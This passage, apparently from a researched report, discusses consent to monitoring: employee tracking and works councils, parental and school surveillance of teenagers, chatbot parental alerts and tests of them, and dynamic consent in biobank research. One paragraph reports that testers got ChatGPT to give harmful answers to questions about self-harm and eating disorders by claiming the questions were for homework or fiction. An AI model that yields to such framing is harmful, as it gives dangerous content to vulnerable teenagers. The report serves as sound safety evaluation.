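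The company could find out by running a larger trial in which everyone has the same right, but some clerks exercise it with one click and others by filling in a short form. More people would presumably use the one-click version. If the one-click group rated the monitoring no fairer than the form group did, having the right would matter more than using it. The form would have to be only a minor nuisance, since a long one would start to look like the company was denying the right.

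The difference matters because an employer could gain most of the goodwill from an off switch that employees are afraid to use. Participants in the laboratory had no jobs to lose, but a manager who can see when a clerk turns off the screenshots may wonder what she was doing. Clerks who expect this will leave the program running.

The pressure to accept monitoring can build on itself. If most clerks leave monitoring on, and their manager assumes that anyone who turns it off is a little lazier than average, the most diligent of those who turned it off have a reason to turn it back on to show that they have nothing to hide. The remaining group then looks worse, so the next most diligent do the same. Eventually, only people with something to hide or unusually strong feelings about privacy keep monitoring off, even though everyone has the right to do so.

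An employer that wanted employees to feel free to pause monitoring could hide from managers who had done so, but an obvious gap in an employee's daily summary could still reveal it. A simpler method is to turn monitoring off for everyone at the same times, such as during lunch and for the last hour of the day, so that nobody has to choose. This protects employees but takes away their individual control, and it doesn't help someone who needs privacy at eleven in the morning. Combining shared unmonitored hours with a few private pauses for each employee would cover more cases, if the summaries left out the same amount of time for everyone.

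### Whether a union or works council can agree for everyone

An employee who refuses monitoring stands out unless the whole office refuses too. Meta's employees got their 30-minute pause after a petition, not through private requests. According to NewsTimes' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026), the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects American workers who organize to improve their conditions. The article also reports that a group of Meta's British staff began a union drive.

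The GDPR allows countries to set more specific rules for employees' data by law or by collective agreement, as Wikborg Rein notes. Germany has one of the strongest systems. If employees there have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

Such an agreement has some qualities that an individual employee's consent lacks. The council can hire an expert, ask how the program calculates its scores, and refuse without putting any one person's job at risk. It can also bargain for terms that no clerk could obtain alone, such as a ban on using screenshots in appraisals. Consultation is weaker, because an employer can consult people and then do what it had already planned. In the OECD's survey, managers at almost two-thirds of firms with tools for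 managing workers reported consulting employees or their representatives.

The objection is that consent gives up a person's own protection, so a majority can't consent for her. In GAO's interviews, a researcher worried that older workers who need frequent breaks for their health might skip them to avoid seeming unproductive. Most of an office could accept a program that counts idle minutes because it would affect them little, and the council might agree to it in exchange for higher pay. The colleague with a bad back would then be harmed most by a deal others made. Colleagues abroad whose messages the program also captures would have had no vote.

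The EU's Court of Justice limited this risk in December 2024, in a German case about a company that had moved personnel data to new cloud software under a works agreement. It ruled that such agreements must meet the GDPR's requirements, including necessity, and that courts may review them fully. A works council therefore can't authorize monitoring that would otherwise be unlawful. Its agreement is best understood as a check on the employer's power on top of the legal limits, and the clerk keeps their own right to object.

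Revoking a collective agreement is harder than withdrawing consent, and the clerk can't do it herself. Her works council can normally end a German works agreement with three months' notice. But where a conciliation board has the power to settle the matter, as it does for monitoring technology, the old terms continue until new ones replace them, so the program keeps running during the renegotiation.

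The agreement could instead expire after a year, and require the recording to stop then, unless the council renewed it. To continue, the employer would have to make its case again with a year's evidence of what the program had achieved. The agreement could also let an employee with a medical or family reason apply to the council for an exemption, without having to explain the reason to the manager who reads her summary.

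## Monitoring children and teenagers

A works council agrees to monitoring on behalf of adults who can vote it out. A parent or school can also agree on behalf of a 14-year-old, but he can't remove his parent from that role, and he usually has to attend school. Letting adults decide suits a small child, who can't judge what an app does with his messages, but it is much less suitable for a 17-year-old, who will make such decisions alone in a few months.

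### Assent and the growing capacity to decide

American rules for research on children require a parent's permission and the assent of any child capable of giving it. The rules define assent as active agreement, so a child who doesn't object has not necessarily assented. An ethics committee decides which children are capable, considering their age, maturity and state of mind. It can let a study proceed without assent if the study may directly benefit the child's health or well-being in a way that nothing outside the research can.

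Parents do not need their children's consent to monitor them. Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026) surveyed Dutch families for *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*. They obtained consent from every teenager, and also from a parent if the teenager was under 16, although the parents could track the same teenagers without asking them.

English law recognizes that children gradually become able to make their own decisions. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they fully understand what it involves. Courts have been slower to respect a teenager's refusal. In 1992 the Court of Appeal approved moving a 16-year-old with anorexia to a specialist unit against her wishes.

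Psychological research gives some support to treating children and teenagers differently. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning ability reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint kept developing into adulthood. A 16-year-old can therefore probably judge a monitoring app about as well as an adult when calm, but may judge it much less well when desperate, which is when an alert would matter most. This is a reason to settle the terms with the teenager in advance.

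The research rules also suggest how much weight a teenager's refusal should carry. It should be decisive when the monitoring mainly serves someone else, such as a company that wants to train a model on his conversations. It should carry less weight when the monitoring protects him from serious harm and nothing less intrusive would work. In the many cases between these, what is being monitored matters. Boele and colleagues note that teenagers tend to accept their parents' authority over safety and shared rules but regard some parts of their lives as personal and outside that authority.

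A system that treats everyone from 13 to 17 alike will be either too loose for the youngest or too strict for the oldest. If the rules change with age, a 13-year-old might be entitled to know what the app reads and to have a parent reconsider the monitoring every birthday. At 16, he might be able to stop the app from reading his messages but not from sending alerts about suicide, and at 17 he might choose who receives those alerts. The exact ages are debatable, and a family with a seriously ill child would reasonably choose others.

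### What the law requires

Laws on children's data mostly protect the parent's right to decide. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The child does not have to agree.

Under the GDPR, when an online service relies on consent, a child can give it without a parent from age 16, or from as young as 13 where national law allows. The regulation's preamble adds that preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent. Some children need help with a problem that they can't tell a parent about or that involves the parent.

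Under the Children's Code from Britain's data-protection regulator, an online service that lets parents monitor a child's activity or location should give the child an obvious sign while they are doing so. An app designed to stay hidden on a child's phone would fall short of that standard. The code applies to companies, though, and parents have no matching duty to tell the child.

### How chatbot companies alert parents

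OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. It added to them on 18 August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. An alert involves four steps:

1. Linking: either the parent or the teenager sends an email invitation to connect their accounts, according to Consumer Reports.
2. Detection: software looks for signs that the teenager might hurt themselves, including signs of disordered eating.
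3. Review: a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent.
4. Message: the parent receives a warning but not the conversation.

In July 2026 OpenAI said it would also notify linked parents when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

Linking needs the teenager's cooperation, so the teenager knows about the monitoring and comes fairly close to assenting to it. When OpenAI launched the controls, it said that teenagers could unlink their accounts but that it would notify the parent if they did. The controls apply only while the accounts are linked, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, so unlinking ends the alerts. But a teenager who unlinks will have to explain why to a parent, much as an employee who turns off screenshots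 might have to explain that to a manager. Agreeing to the link also tells teenagers only that alerts are possible, so they may not know when a parent has received one.

A teenager who wants to avoid this monitoring can register as an adult. OpenAI tries to predict users' ages from signals such as what they talk about and when they are active. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested this age prediction over many days with accounts registered to adults. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

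Meta's alerts, which began in July 2026, work similarly. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for clear references to self-harm in conversations with Meta AI. A person reviews every flagged conversation before an alert is sent. The parent doesn't see the teenager's exact message but receives advice on how to raise the subject. Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive alerts. The alerts were initially limited to the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to extend them to other countries by the end of the year. When Meta launched the supervision tools in 2022, a teenager had to agree to supervision and could end it.

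Meta notifies the parent even if a reviewer can't tell what the teenager meant. That seems sensible if a false alarm leads to an awkward but kind conversation. It is riskier if the teenager's father hits him, or if he mentioned in the same conversation that he is gay and his parents now want to know what upset him. An adult who uses ChatGPT can choose a friend as a trusted contact, but a teenager's alert goes to the linked parent, even though some teenagers need that choice more than most adults do.

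### Whether the alerts arrive

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group until recently called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested ChatGPT's alerts for its report *Safety Not Found*. Researchers created accounts for four fictional 13-year-olds, one each in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and linked each account to a parent's. From 13 to 16 October 2026, they asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each teenager's account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

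*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. The Irish parent later received a second warning, saying OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. All three warnings concerned suicide and self-harm, and no parent received one about the questions on eating disorders or drugs, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) also reports.

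The researchers judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful. They then pressed it on the other 71, often by saying the question was for homework or fiction, and got 49 more harmful answers. OpenAI replied that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products. The figures show how ChatGPT responds to a persistent questioner. They don't measure how often an ordinary teenager gets a dangerous answer, or the alerts, which depend on what the teenager seems likely to do.

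Four accounts are too few to show that OpenAI protects European teenagers better than North American ones. If two of the four parents had been picked at random to receive warnings, the chance of picking the British and Irish ones would have been one in six. The test does show that identical questions can produce a warning within minutes on one account and none on another. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the software missed the North American conversations or a reviewer dismissed them.

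In a larger test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert arrived. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester posing as a 13-year-old who talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. In a 30-minute test, another spoke of making a plan to end her life. Some conversations lasted an hour. In all, 450 prompts about teenagers' safety set off two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

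The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only for accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks, and it suspects that the system relies more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a message is. The British and Irish warnings don't fit that explanation well, because they came within minutes of the first questions about suicide. OpenAI may have changed the system between the tests, or different reviewers may have reached different decisions. Reviewers may also have recognized some of the conversations as tests, in which case the results understate how well the alerts work for real teenagers.

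Alerts may also arrive too late. In an earlier assessment by Common Sense Media, warnings about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive.

Unreliable alerts can still help the parents who receive them, but parents who receive none may take that as good news. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 teenagers with linked accounts talk to a chatbot about killing themselves in a given month, and that the company alerts half of their parents. Ignoring false alarms, 990 parents hear nothing, and 10 of them have a child who is thinking about suicide. For a parent who hears nothing, the chance of having such a child has fallen only from 2% to about 1%. If the system caught 90% of cases, it would fall to about 0.2%. A mother who stops asking her son how he is because she expects the app to tell her could easily end up knowing less than before.

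### Software that schools use

American schools often scan what students write in their school accounts, including documents, emails and chats. Gaggle, one of the best-known suppliers, uses AI to flag signs of self-harm, violence, bullying or nudity. Its employees review the flagged material and alert the school to anything that seems serious. The school may then contact parents or the police. The scanning continues in the evening and at weekends, when a student may be using a school laptop because the family has no other computer.

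Students and parents usually sign an acceptable-use policy at the start of the school year. The school has then given notice, and sometimes has a parent's permission, but a student who can't do the homework without signing has hardly assented. Under the federal Children's Internet Protection Act, a school that wants certain discounts on internet access must have a policy of monitoring students' online activity, though the act doesn't require it to track what each student does.

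In 2025 the Associated Press analyzed Gaggle's alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. The district received more than 1,200 alerts over ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them not to be real problems. More than 200 came from homework. Gaggle also wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures as containing nudity.

Roughly 400 of the alerts were therefore worth someone's time, a much higher share than software searching for rare threats would achieve without human review. But that category covers everything from bullying to suicide, so the figure doesn't show how often a student's life was at risk. The district also counted only the alerts it received, so nobody knows how many distressed students Gaggle missed.

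A false alarm can seriously harm a student. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. The software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. She spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother accepted that the joke was stupid. An adult who had read the whole exchange and talked to the girl might have recognized it as a stupid joke before anyone called the police.

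Accurate alerts can also do harm, because they reveal things that students had told nobody at school. When journalists from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press requested records about monitoring from the school district in Vancouver, Washington, the district mistakenly sent them almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including poems, personal essays and accounts of depression. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender, so the software may have outed them to staff.

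In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, 29% of LGBTQ students at schools that used monitoring software said it had outed them or someone they knew. Many classmates can know about the same outing, so the share of students who were themselves outed must be smaller. In the group's 2021 survey, 58% of students said they didn't share their true thoughts online because they knew they were monitored. As with chatbots, the software can detect less when people hold back what they think.

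Schools and suppliers credit monitoring software with saving lives, and some of these accounts are probably true. Ayer and colleagues (2023) interviewed school staff and others for the research organization RAND and heard that alerts had identified students whose distress nobody had noticed. But they found little research on whether the alerts are accurate or prevent suicides. A student's survival after an alert doesn't prove that the alert prevented a suicide, since most teenagers who write about suicide do not go on to kill themselves.

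A controlled comparison would have to be very large to show whether monitoring software prevents suicides. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 students die by suicide each year, and that the software would prevent a fifth of those deaths. A district with 10,000 students would expect about one death a year with or without the software, so it could not tell from its own record whether the software worked. In a year, a million students with the software would have about 80 deaths and a million without it about 100, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. After four years the expected totals would be 320 and 400, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. Only a state or a large supplier could run such a study. Smaller studies could still measure hospital visits for self-harm, which are far more common than deaths, and whether students seek help more or less often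 once monitoring begins.

### How parents come to know things

Parents monitor their children far more often than schools or chatbots raise alerts. In October 2024, Boele and colleagues surveyed 525 Dutch teenagers aged 11 to 18 and one parent of each. The parents reported how often they digitally checked their teenager's school performance, location and bank account, and all but two (99.6%) checked at least one.

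The table shows how common each kind of tracking was. The last two columns show how strongly frequent tracking was associated with overprotective parenting, as the parent and the teenager each described it. Zero would mean no association.

| What parents tracked | Ever | At least several times a week | Overprotection, parent's view | Overprotection, teenager's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School performance | 96.4% | 48.0% | .14 | .19 |
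| Location | 65.7% | 29.1% | .18 | .06 (could be chance) |
| Finances | 90.1% | 13.1% | .13 | .16 |

The 99.6% figure includes parents who look at the school's website a few times a year, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Most teenagers accepted tracking of their grades and money. About a quarter said location tracking was not okay, but fewer than 1% rejected all three kinds of tracking.

More frequent tracking had no reliable relationship with teenagers' anxiety, depression or frustrated sense of autonomy. It was weakly associated with overprotective parenting, parents' discomfort with uncertainty and their view of the world as dangerous. Parents who often checked school performance described themselves as more emotionally supportive, so frequent checking isn't simply a sign of bad parenting.

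This result should reassure parents somewhat about the kinds of tracking the survey covered. A sample of 525 would usually reveal a correlation of about .12 or larger, so tracking probably has no strong connection with well-being, but it could have a weak one. However, the survey covered only one point in time. Tracking might harm some teenagers and help others, or parents might check more when a child seems unhappy and thereby keep things from getting worse. The survey also didn't ask about reading messages, which teenagers may consider much more private than their grades.

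The study also didn't compare secret tracking with open tracking. In a follow-up with 271 parent-teenager pairs, between 4% and 7% of teenagers (fewer than 20 families for each subject) believed they weren't tracked when their parent said they were. Some of them may have forgotten being told. Many of the other teenagers overestimated how often their parents looked.

Tracking is also a poor substitute for conversation. Researchers used to measure how much parents knew about their teenagers, call it monitoring, and observe that well-monitored teenagers got into less trouble. Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr (2000) studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, and found that this knowledge came mainly from what the children chose to tell their parents, rather than from questioning or rules. Of these sources, what children chose to tell was also the most closely linked to less delinquency.

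Some of that link must run the other way, because a boy who has done nothing wrong can talk about his evening more freely. Parents who want to know more still have good reason to make talking easy. Ying, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Parental Monitoring, Parent-Adolescent Communication, and Adolescents’ Trust in Their Parents in China*, surveyed 3,349 students aged 12 to 15. Trust in parents was higher when parents knew more about the teenager's life (a correlation of .52) and lower when they imposed more negative control (−.51). It was most closely related to good communication (.78). One question about parents' knowledge asked whether they started conversations about the teenager's free time, which is very different from reading messages through an app.

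Snooping on teenagers appears to leave parents knowing less about them. Skyler Hawk and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch teenagers, about 13 years old at the start, and both of their parents for three years. When teenagers felt that their parents invaded their privacy, both parents reported knowing less about them a year later. The teenagers' growing secrecy helped explain the drop for mothers but not for fathers.

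The study followed the same families over time, which makes it less likely that secrecy simply provoked the snooping but doesn't rule out other causes, such as a divorce that made everyone warier. It also relied on what teenagers noticed, so it can't show whether undiscovered snooping does harm.

### Secret checks when a child may be in danger

The strongest reason for checking in secret is that a frightened parent who asks may not get a true answer. A depressed teenager can say he is fine, and can delete his messages if he knows his mother is about to read them. A year of resentment matters little compared with his life. Biernesser, Montano and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression*, note that secrecy is especially harmful when a parent may need to respond to suicidal thoughts.

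A mother with enough evidence that her son may be suicidal to justify secretly reading his messages usually has enough to act openly. She can ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide, stay with him, and call a doctor or a crisis line. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research and found no study in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts, though many parents fear that the question will plant the idea. Waiting to see what a monitoring app finds could waste hours in which she might have helped him.

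A parent who reads a teenager's messages may misunderstand them. Biernesser and colleagues interviewed 23 young people in treatment for depression in Pittsburgh and 23 parents. The young people described social media as a place to express their feelings honestly, often through song lyrics or rants. Parents tended to see the posts as inconsequential, or as something to do when bored. A parent who reads such posts without asking about them might dismiss a real warning or be alarmed by a song lyric. The interviews took place in 2013 and 2014 with families already in treatment, so other parents might understand their children's posts better or worse.

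Secrecy has a clearer advantage when the danger comes from someone else. If an adult is grooming the boy online and has persuaded him to hide it, telling the boy about the check could alert that adult, who might delete evidence or arrange to meet him sooner. The supermarket in *López Ribalda* had a similar reason to hide its cameras, and the court's conditions apply fairly well at home. The mother should have a specific and serious suspicion, and no open method that would work in time. She should look only at what is relevant to the danger, and stop once she knows whether her suspicion is right.

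A parent who secretly checks on her son should tell him afterward, unless that would put him in danger. If she acts on what she finds, he will probably realize she looked. If she finds nothing and keeps quiet, she will be tempted to look again the next time she is worried, and a single check can turn into years of monitoring through an app. Telling him gives him a chance to be angry and gives her a reason to look only when she could defend it to him.

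A family can settle most of this before anything goes wrong. The mother could tell her son that she won't read his messages unless she has good reason to think he is in serious danger, in which case she might not ask first. He would then know the rule but not when a check might happen, like the players in the trust games with unannounced checks. At 14, he could help decide what counts as serious danger. He could also name an aunt or a teacher to look in her place, since his phone may contain things he would rather his mother never read.

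## Dynamic consent in medical research: how it works and what trials found

Monitoring terms that suit a boy at 14 may not suit him at 16, so a family should expect to revise them. Medical researchers have the same problem with people who donate blood or DNA for studies that may run for decades. Some have tried to solve it with dynamic consent, which lets participants use a website or app to see what they have permitted and to change or withdraw particular permissions. A few of these systems have now run long enough to show how people use them.

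### Why biobanks outgrew the signed form

A biobank stores biological samples and links them to information about the donors' health. The traditional consent form describes a single study, but a biobank supplies many. Thompson and McNamee (2017) point out in *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* that the later uses may be impossible to know when a donor joins. For example, someone who gave blood in 2005 could not have had an opinion about a technique invented in 2020.

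Asking every donor again before each new study is slow and expensive, and biobanks lose the donors they can't find. Many biobanks therefore rely on broad consent, in which the donor gives one permission for a wide range of future research and a committee usually reviews each project. Donors can still withdraw, but that right is of little use if they never hear what the research is.

Broad consent also carries a legal risk. In 2013 Sweden's data-protection authority temporarily suspended LifeGene, a population biobank that had already recruited many people. According to *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare et al., 2017), the authority thought LifeGene's broad consent did not describe the research well enough to satisfy forthcoming rules.

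### One donor's settings

Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) describe the design in detail in an article also called *Dynamic consent*. Suppose a woman donates blood to a biobank that uses this design.

The participant first chooses what researchers may do with her data. She might permit any study of heart disease, ask to decide case by case about studies of mental illness, and refuse all commercial use. If she would rather not make these choices, she can give broad consent. The biobank decides which options to offer. Software then attaches her choices to her data in machine-readable form, so a laboratory abroad that receives the data also receives the limits on its use.

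When someone proposes a study of mental illness, the biobank notifies the participant and she says yes or no. She can choose whether to hear by letter, email or text message, and how often. If she falls ill, she can stop the messages for a while without leaving the biobank.

She can also change any of these choices later. Under older arrangements, a donor who objected to one kind of research often had to accept it or leave altogether. She can withdraw from that research and stay in the rest, and Kaye and colleagues expect fewer people to leave as a result. The biobank also reports what researchers have learned from the samples, which helps donors decide whether to continue.

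Kaye and colleagues hoped that all this would increase public trust and make recruitment cheaper. In 2014 these were mostly predictions.

### Ten years in an Alpine valley

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. It investigates chronic disease and aging in the Vinschgau, a valley in northern Italy, and had recruited 13,393 adults by 2018.

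Before the first visit, each participant received a brochure. At the study center they watched a nine-minute film about the research, its risks and their rights. The film cut the time staff spent on further explanation from about 20 minutes to less than five, according to *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* (Pattaro, Gögele and colleagues, 2015). Participants then filled in the consent form on a screen, with an assistant available to help.

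Much of the form was not optional. Anyone who refused to let CHRIS store their data, for example, could not take part. But participants could freely decide five matters and revise them later, online or by telephone:

- whether CHRIS may share their coded data with research partners
- whether it may share them through databases open to other scientists
- whether it may contact them again
- what happens to their samples if they die or lose the capacity to decide
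- which findings about their own health they want to hear.

Participants who wanted to withdraw could ask CHRIS to delete their data and destroy their samples, to keep using their data without contacting them again, or to use their data and samples only in studies already under way.

Of 13,389 participants, all but 42 let CHRIS share their data with partners, and all but 190 allowed sharing through databases. They differed more on what should happen after their death. The research could continue for 86%, while 9% wanted their samples and data made anonymous and 5% wanted them destroyed.

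Only 22 CHRIS participants, about one in 600, changed any choice between 2011 and 2018. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, although one came more than five years later. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, nevertheless consider the design a success. In a 2014 survey, participants said they valued being able to change their choices. CHRIS also consulted participants in 2018 when it revised its policy on telling them about genetic findings, and then rewrote the question about this on the consent form. Participants therefore influenced the study's rules, which they couldn't have done just by changing their own settings.

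### The Australian trial

CHRIS had no comparison group, so it can't show whether dynamic consent made people more trusting. Australian Genomics, a national research network, tried to find out. It built a website called CTRL and offered it to people who had already joined a study of inherited heart conditions.

*Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) describes two rounds of invitations. Recruiters first offered the website to 226 people as they joined the study, and 35 (15.5%) registered. The team later emailed 474 people who had either not responded or never received an offer, and 56 (11.8%) registered. The 91 people who registered were similar in age and education to those who didn't, although men were more likely than women to accept the later invitation.

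Users made different choices about who could use their data in future research:

| Organization | Users who gave permission |
|---|---|
| Universities | 82.4% |
| Not-for-profit organizations | 80.2% |
| Government | 70.3% |
| Companies | 45.1% |

Of the 91 users, 75 allowed universities to use their data and 41 allowed companies to, so at least 34 allowed universities but not companies. A single yes-or-no question about future research would have misrepresented these users' choices.

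Most users never came back to the website after making these choices. Of the 86 people whose website records were available, 67 (78%) logged in only once. Nobody changed an earlier choice between March 2020 and July 2022. One person looked at the news page, and nobody opened the page for contacting the researchers.

Fifty-eight users had asked to be notified whenever the project shared their data, and 50 of them had received a notification email by the time of the evaluation. None logged back in, even to turn off the emails.

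CTRL users and other participants answered questionnaires about trust, satisfaction, regret over their decisions and knowledge of genetic testing. The researchers found no differences between the two groups but had too few responses to rule any out. They also did not assign people to CTRL at random, and people who choose to register for such a website may already be more trusting, or more wary, than those who don't.

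### Contentment or neglect

The CTRL users may have left their choices alone because they were happy with them, or because they had forgotten the website, lost the password, or never understood that they could change them. The login records would look the same in either case, so they don't show whether dynamic consent was working well or hardly working at all.

A little of the evidence suggests that users were content with their choices. Nineteen of the 86 logged in more than once without changing them, so some may have reviewed their choices and kept them. They might also have returned for another reason, such as updating an address.

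A much larger study, *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence on both explanations. It covered 18,212 people in couples who took a test for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Most enrolled through an extended version of CTRL. Everyone could answer ten optional questions about future research, and anyone who skipped them gave broad consent instead.

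Only 23.5% answered the questions, but most participants had to find them by opening an optional page from a menu, and 91% of the portal users who made no choices never opened it. Another 86 people, most of whom had run into technical trouble, enrolled through a version that showed everyone the questions along the way, and 87% of them answered. That group was small and not randomly chosen, but the gap is so wide that the position of the page probably explains most of it. Many people who gave broad consent had never seen the alternative, so the low response rate doesn't show that a large majority preferred broad consent.

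The record of changes is more encouraging than in the earlier trials, at least at first sight.

| Project | People using the system | People who changed a choice |
|---|---|---|
| CHRIS | 13,393 | 22 (0.2%) |
| CTRL, heart conditions | 91 | 0 |
| Extended CTRL, couples' screening | 4,288 | 282 (6.6%) |

The 282 people changed 1,785 answers between them. About 60% of the changes came within an hour of the person's first answer, so people were probably still filling in the form. In 80% of all changes, someone replaced "unsure" with yes or no. Only 249 changes, or 14%, went from yes to no or the reverse. These figures suggest that people who had made up their minds rarely reversed their answers.

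Forty-two people revised their answers in the week after receiving their test results. The link to the questions was below the link to the results, so some may simply have noticed it. Another 43 people made changes in the three months after an email warned everyone that the website would close and their choices would become final. News that hackers had stolen customers' data from a large telecommunications company had no apparent effect. After a similar theft from a health insurer, one person made five of their answers more restrictive.

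Only 43 of the 4,288 people who had answered the questions, about 1%, responded to the closing notice, which also helps to explain why none of the 50 people in CTRL responded. At a 1% response rate, a group of 50 would more often than not contain no respondents. Even at 5%, there would be about an 8% chance of no responses. CTRL's result therefore shows that most people ignore such emails, but not that everyone does.

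Very few people withdraw from biobanks that use ordinary consent, either. Linus Johnsson and colleagues (2008) studied samples stored by Swedish hospitals and clinics and found that about one in 19,000 patients who had agreed to storage later withdrew. Some of the others must have forgotten that their samples existed.

Preferences can change without anyone recording it. When researchers asked 1,164 donors to a large DNA biobank whether relatives could access their samples after the donor's death, 40% gave an answer that conflicted with the one they had given on joining. Of those, 94% had originally restricted access and now accepted more of it. Careless answers could explain some of the differences, especially if most donors had originally chosen the restrictive option. But if even a quarter of the differences were real changes of mind, one in ten of the donors surveyed had an out-of-date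 preference on file.

In that survey, keeping old choices would mainly have excluded relatives to whom donors would now give access. Keeping old choices is riskier for donors who have become warier. Login records don't identify either group, because they show only people who changed their minds and recorded the change.

To find out whether users who never change their choices are content or have just neglected to update them, researchers would have to ask them again. They could take 1,000 users at random and ask half of them the original questions without showing their earlier answers. The other half would still have the website but wouldn't be asked again. Suppose that within a year 1% of the second group changed a choice on the website, while 15% of the first group gave a different answer when asked. Asking the first group once more a week later would show how much of the 15% was carelessness.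 If 5% contradicted themselves within that week, roughly 10% had probably changed their minds over the year, and the website would have captured only about a tenth of such changes. If nearly 15% contradicted themselves, the users had been content with their original choices.

The researchers should also ask whether people remember that they can change their choices. People who remember and do nothing have made a decision of sorts, but those who have forgotten are in much the same position as donors who signed a paper form.

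### Whether more detailed choices help

Getting people to log on at all seems to depend on personal contact. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a system in Queensland with 99 people, chosen at random from a group who had already agreed to hear about research. Staff reached 67 of them by telephone, of whom 59 agreed to receive the link and 44 logged on. That is a far higher share than CTRL's 15%, but these people had already volunteered once, and the researchers did not follow them long enough to see who returned.

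*Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a consent form for data from heart patients' phones and fitness trackers. One listed every recipient and purpose on a single screen. The other used several screens and let patients choose which data each recipient got. Seven patients aged 55 to 74 tried both.

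When interviewed, most of the seven participants preferred the longer version. Yet participants rated their sense of control higher with the short version (5.6 out of 7) than with the longer one (4.9), and they were equally willing to share data with both. With only seven people, this difference could easily be chance. Pakianathan and colleagues describe a "control-burden paradox", in which patients want detailed control but don't want to spend much effort on it.

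The interviews suggest a way around this, which is to keep the form brief about recipients most people trust and include more questions about the rest. Patients were happy to take shortcuts when their data went to doctors or researchers, but wanted detailed control over sharing with insurers and government. They also wanted to be told early and clearly in the form whether AI would process their data. One assumed that AI processing began as soon as researchers received the data, and another felt "powerless" about it.

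None of these studies shows that dynamic consent increases trust or improves understanding. A group of experts who considered it for research on brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from donors' cells, thought the evidence was too weak to recommend using it widely. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, they also predict that scientists would avoid cells from donors who might withdraw them halfway through an experiment. If so, giving donors more control would reduce their contribution to research, which they presumably joined to support.

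### Who should decide about a study

Some critics object to dynamic consent even if people use it. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, argue that it shifts the ethical review of research to individuals. A committee can spend an afternoon on a proposal, consult a statistician and demand changes, while a donor reading a summary on her phone can only accept or refuse. If donors' consent replaced the committee's review, a badly designed study could go ahead because enough people had agreed to it.

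Dynamic consent may also be unfair to donors. The Ethics Blog (2013), published by a research ethics center at Uppsala University, objects that hundreds of thousands of donors, each with their own login, would serve as "ethical gate-keepers" for life, while researchers could come and go.

Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that this misunderstands how dynamic consent works in practice. CHRIS has an internal committee that controls access to data and samples, an outside ethics board, a scientific board, and an evaluation committee that includes participants. These bodies set the limits within which people make their choices. The Australian projects also share data only with research that has ethical approval. Donors can keep their own data out of an approved study, but a study needs that approval even if donors are willing to take part.

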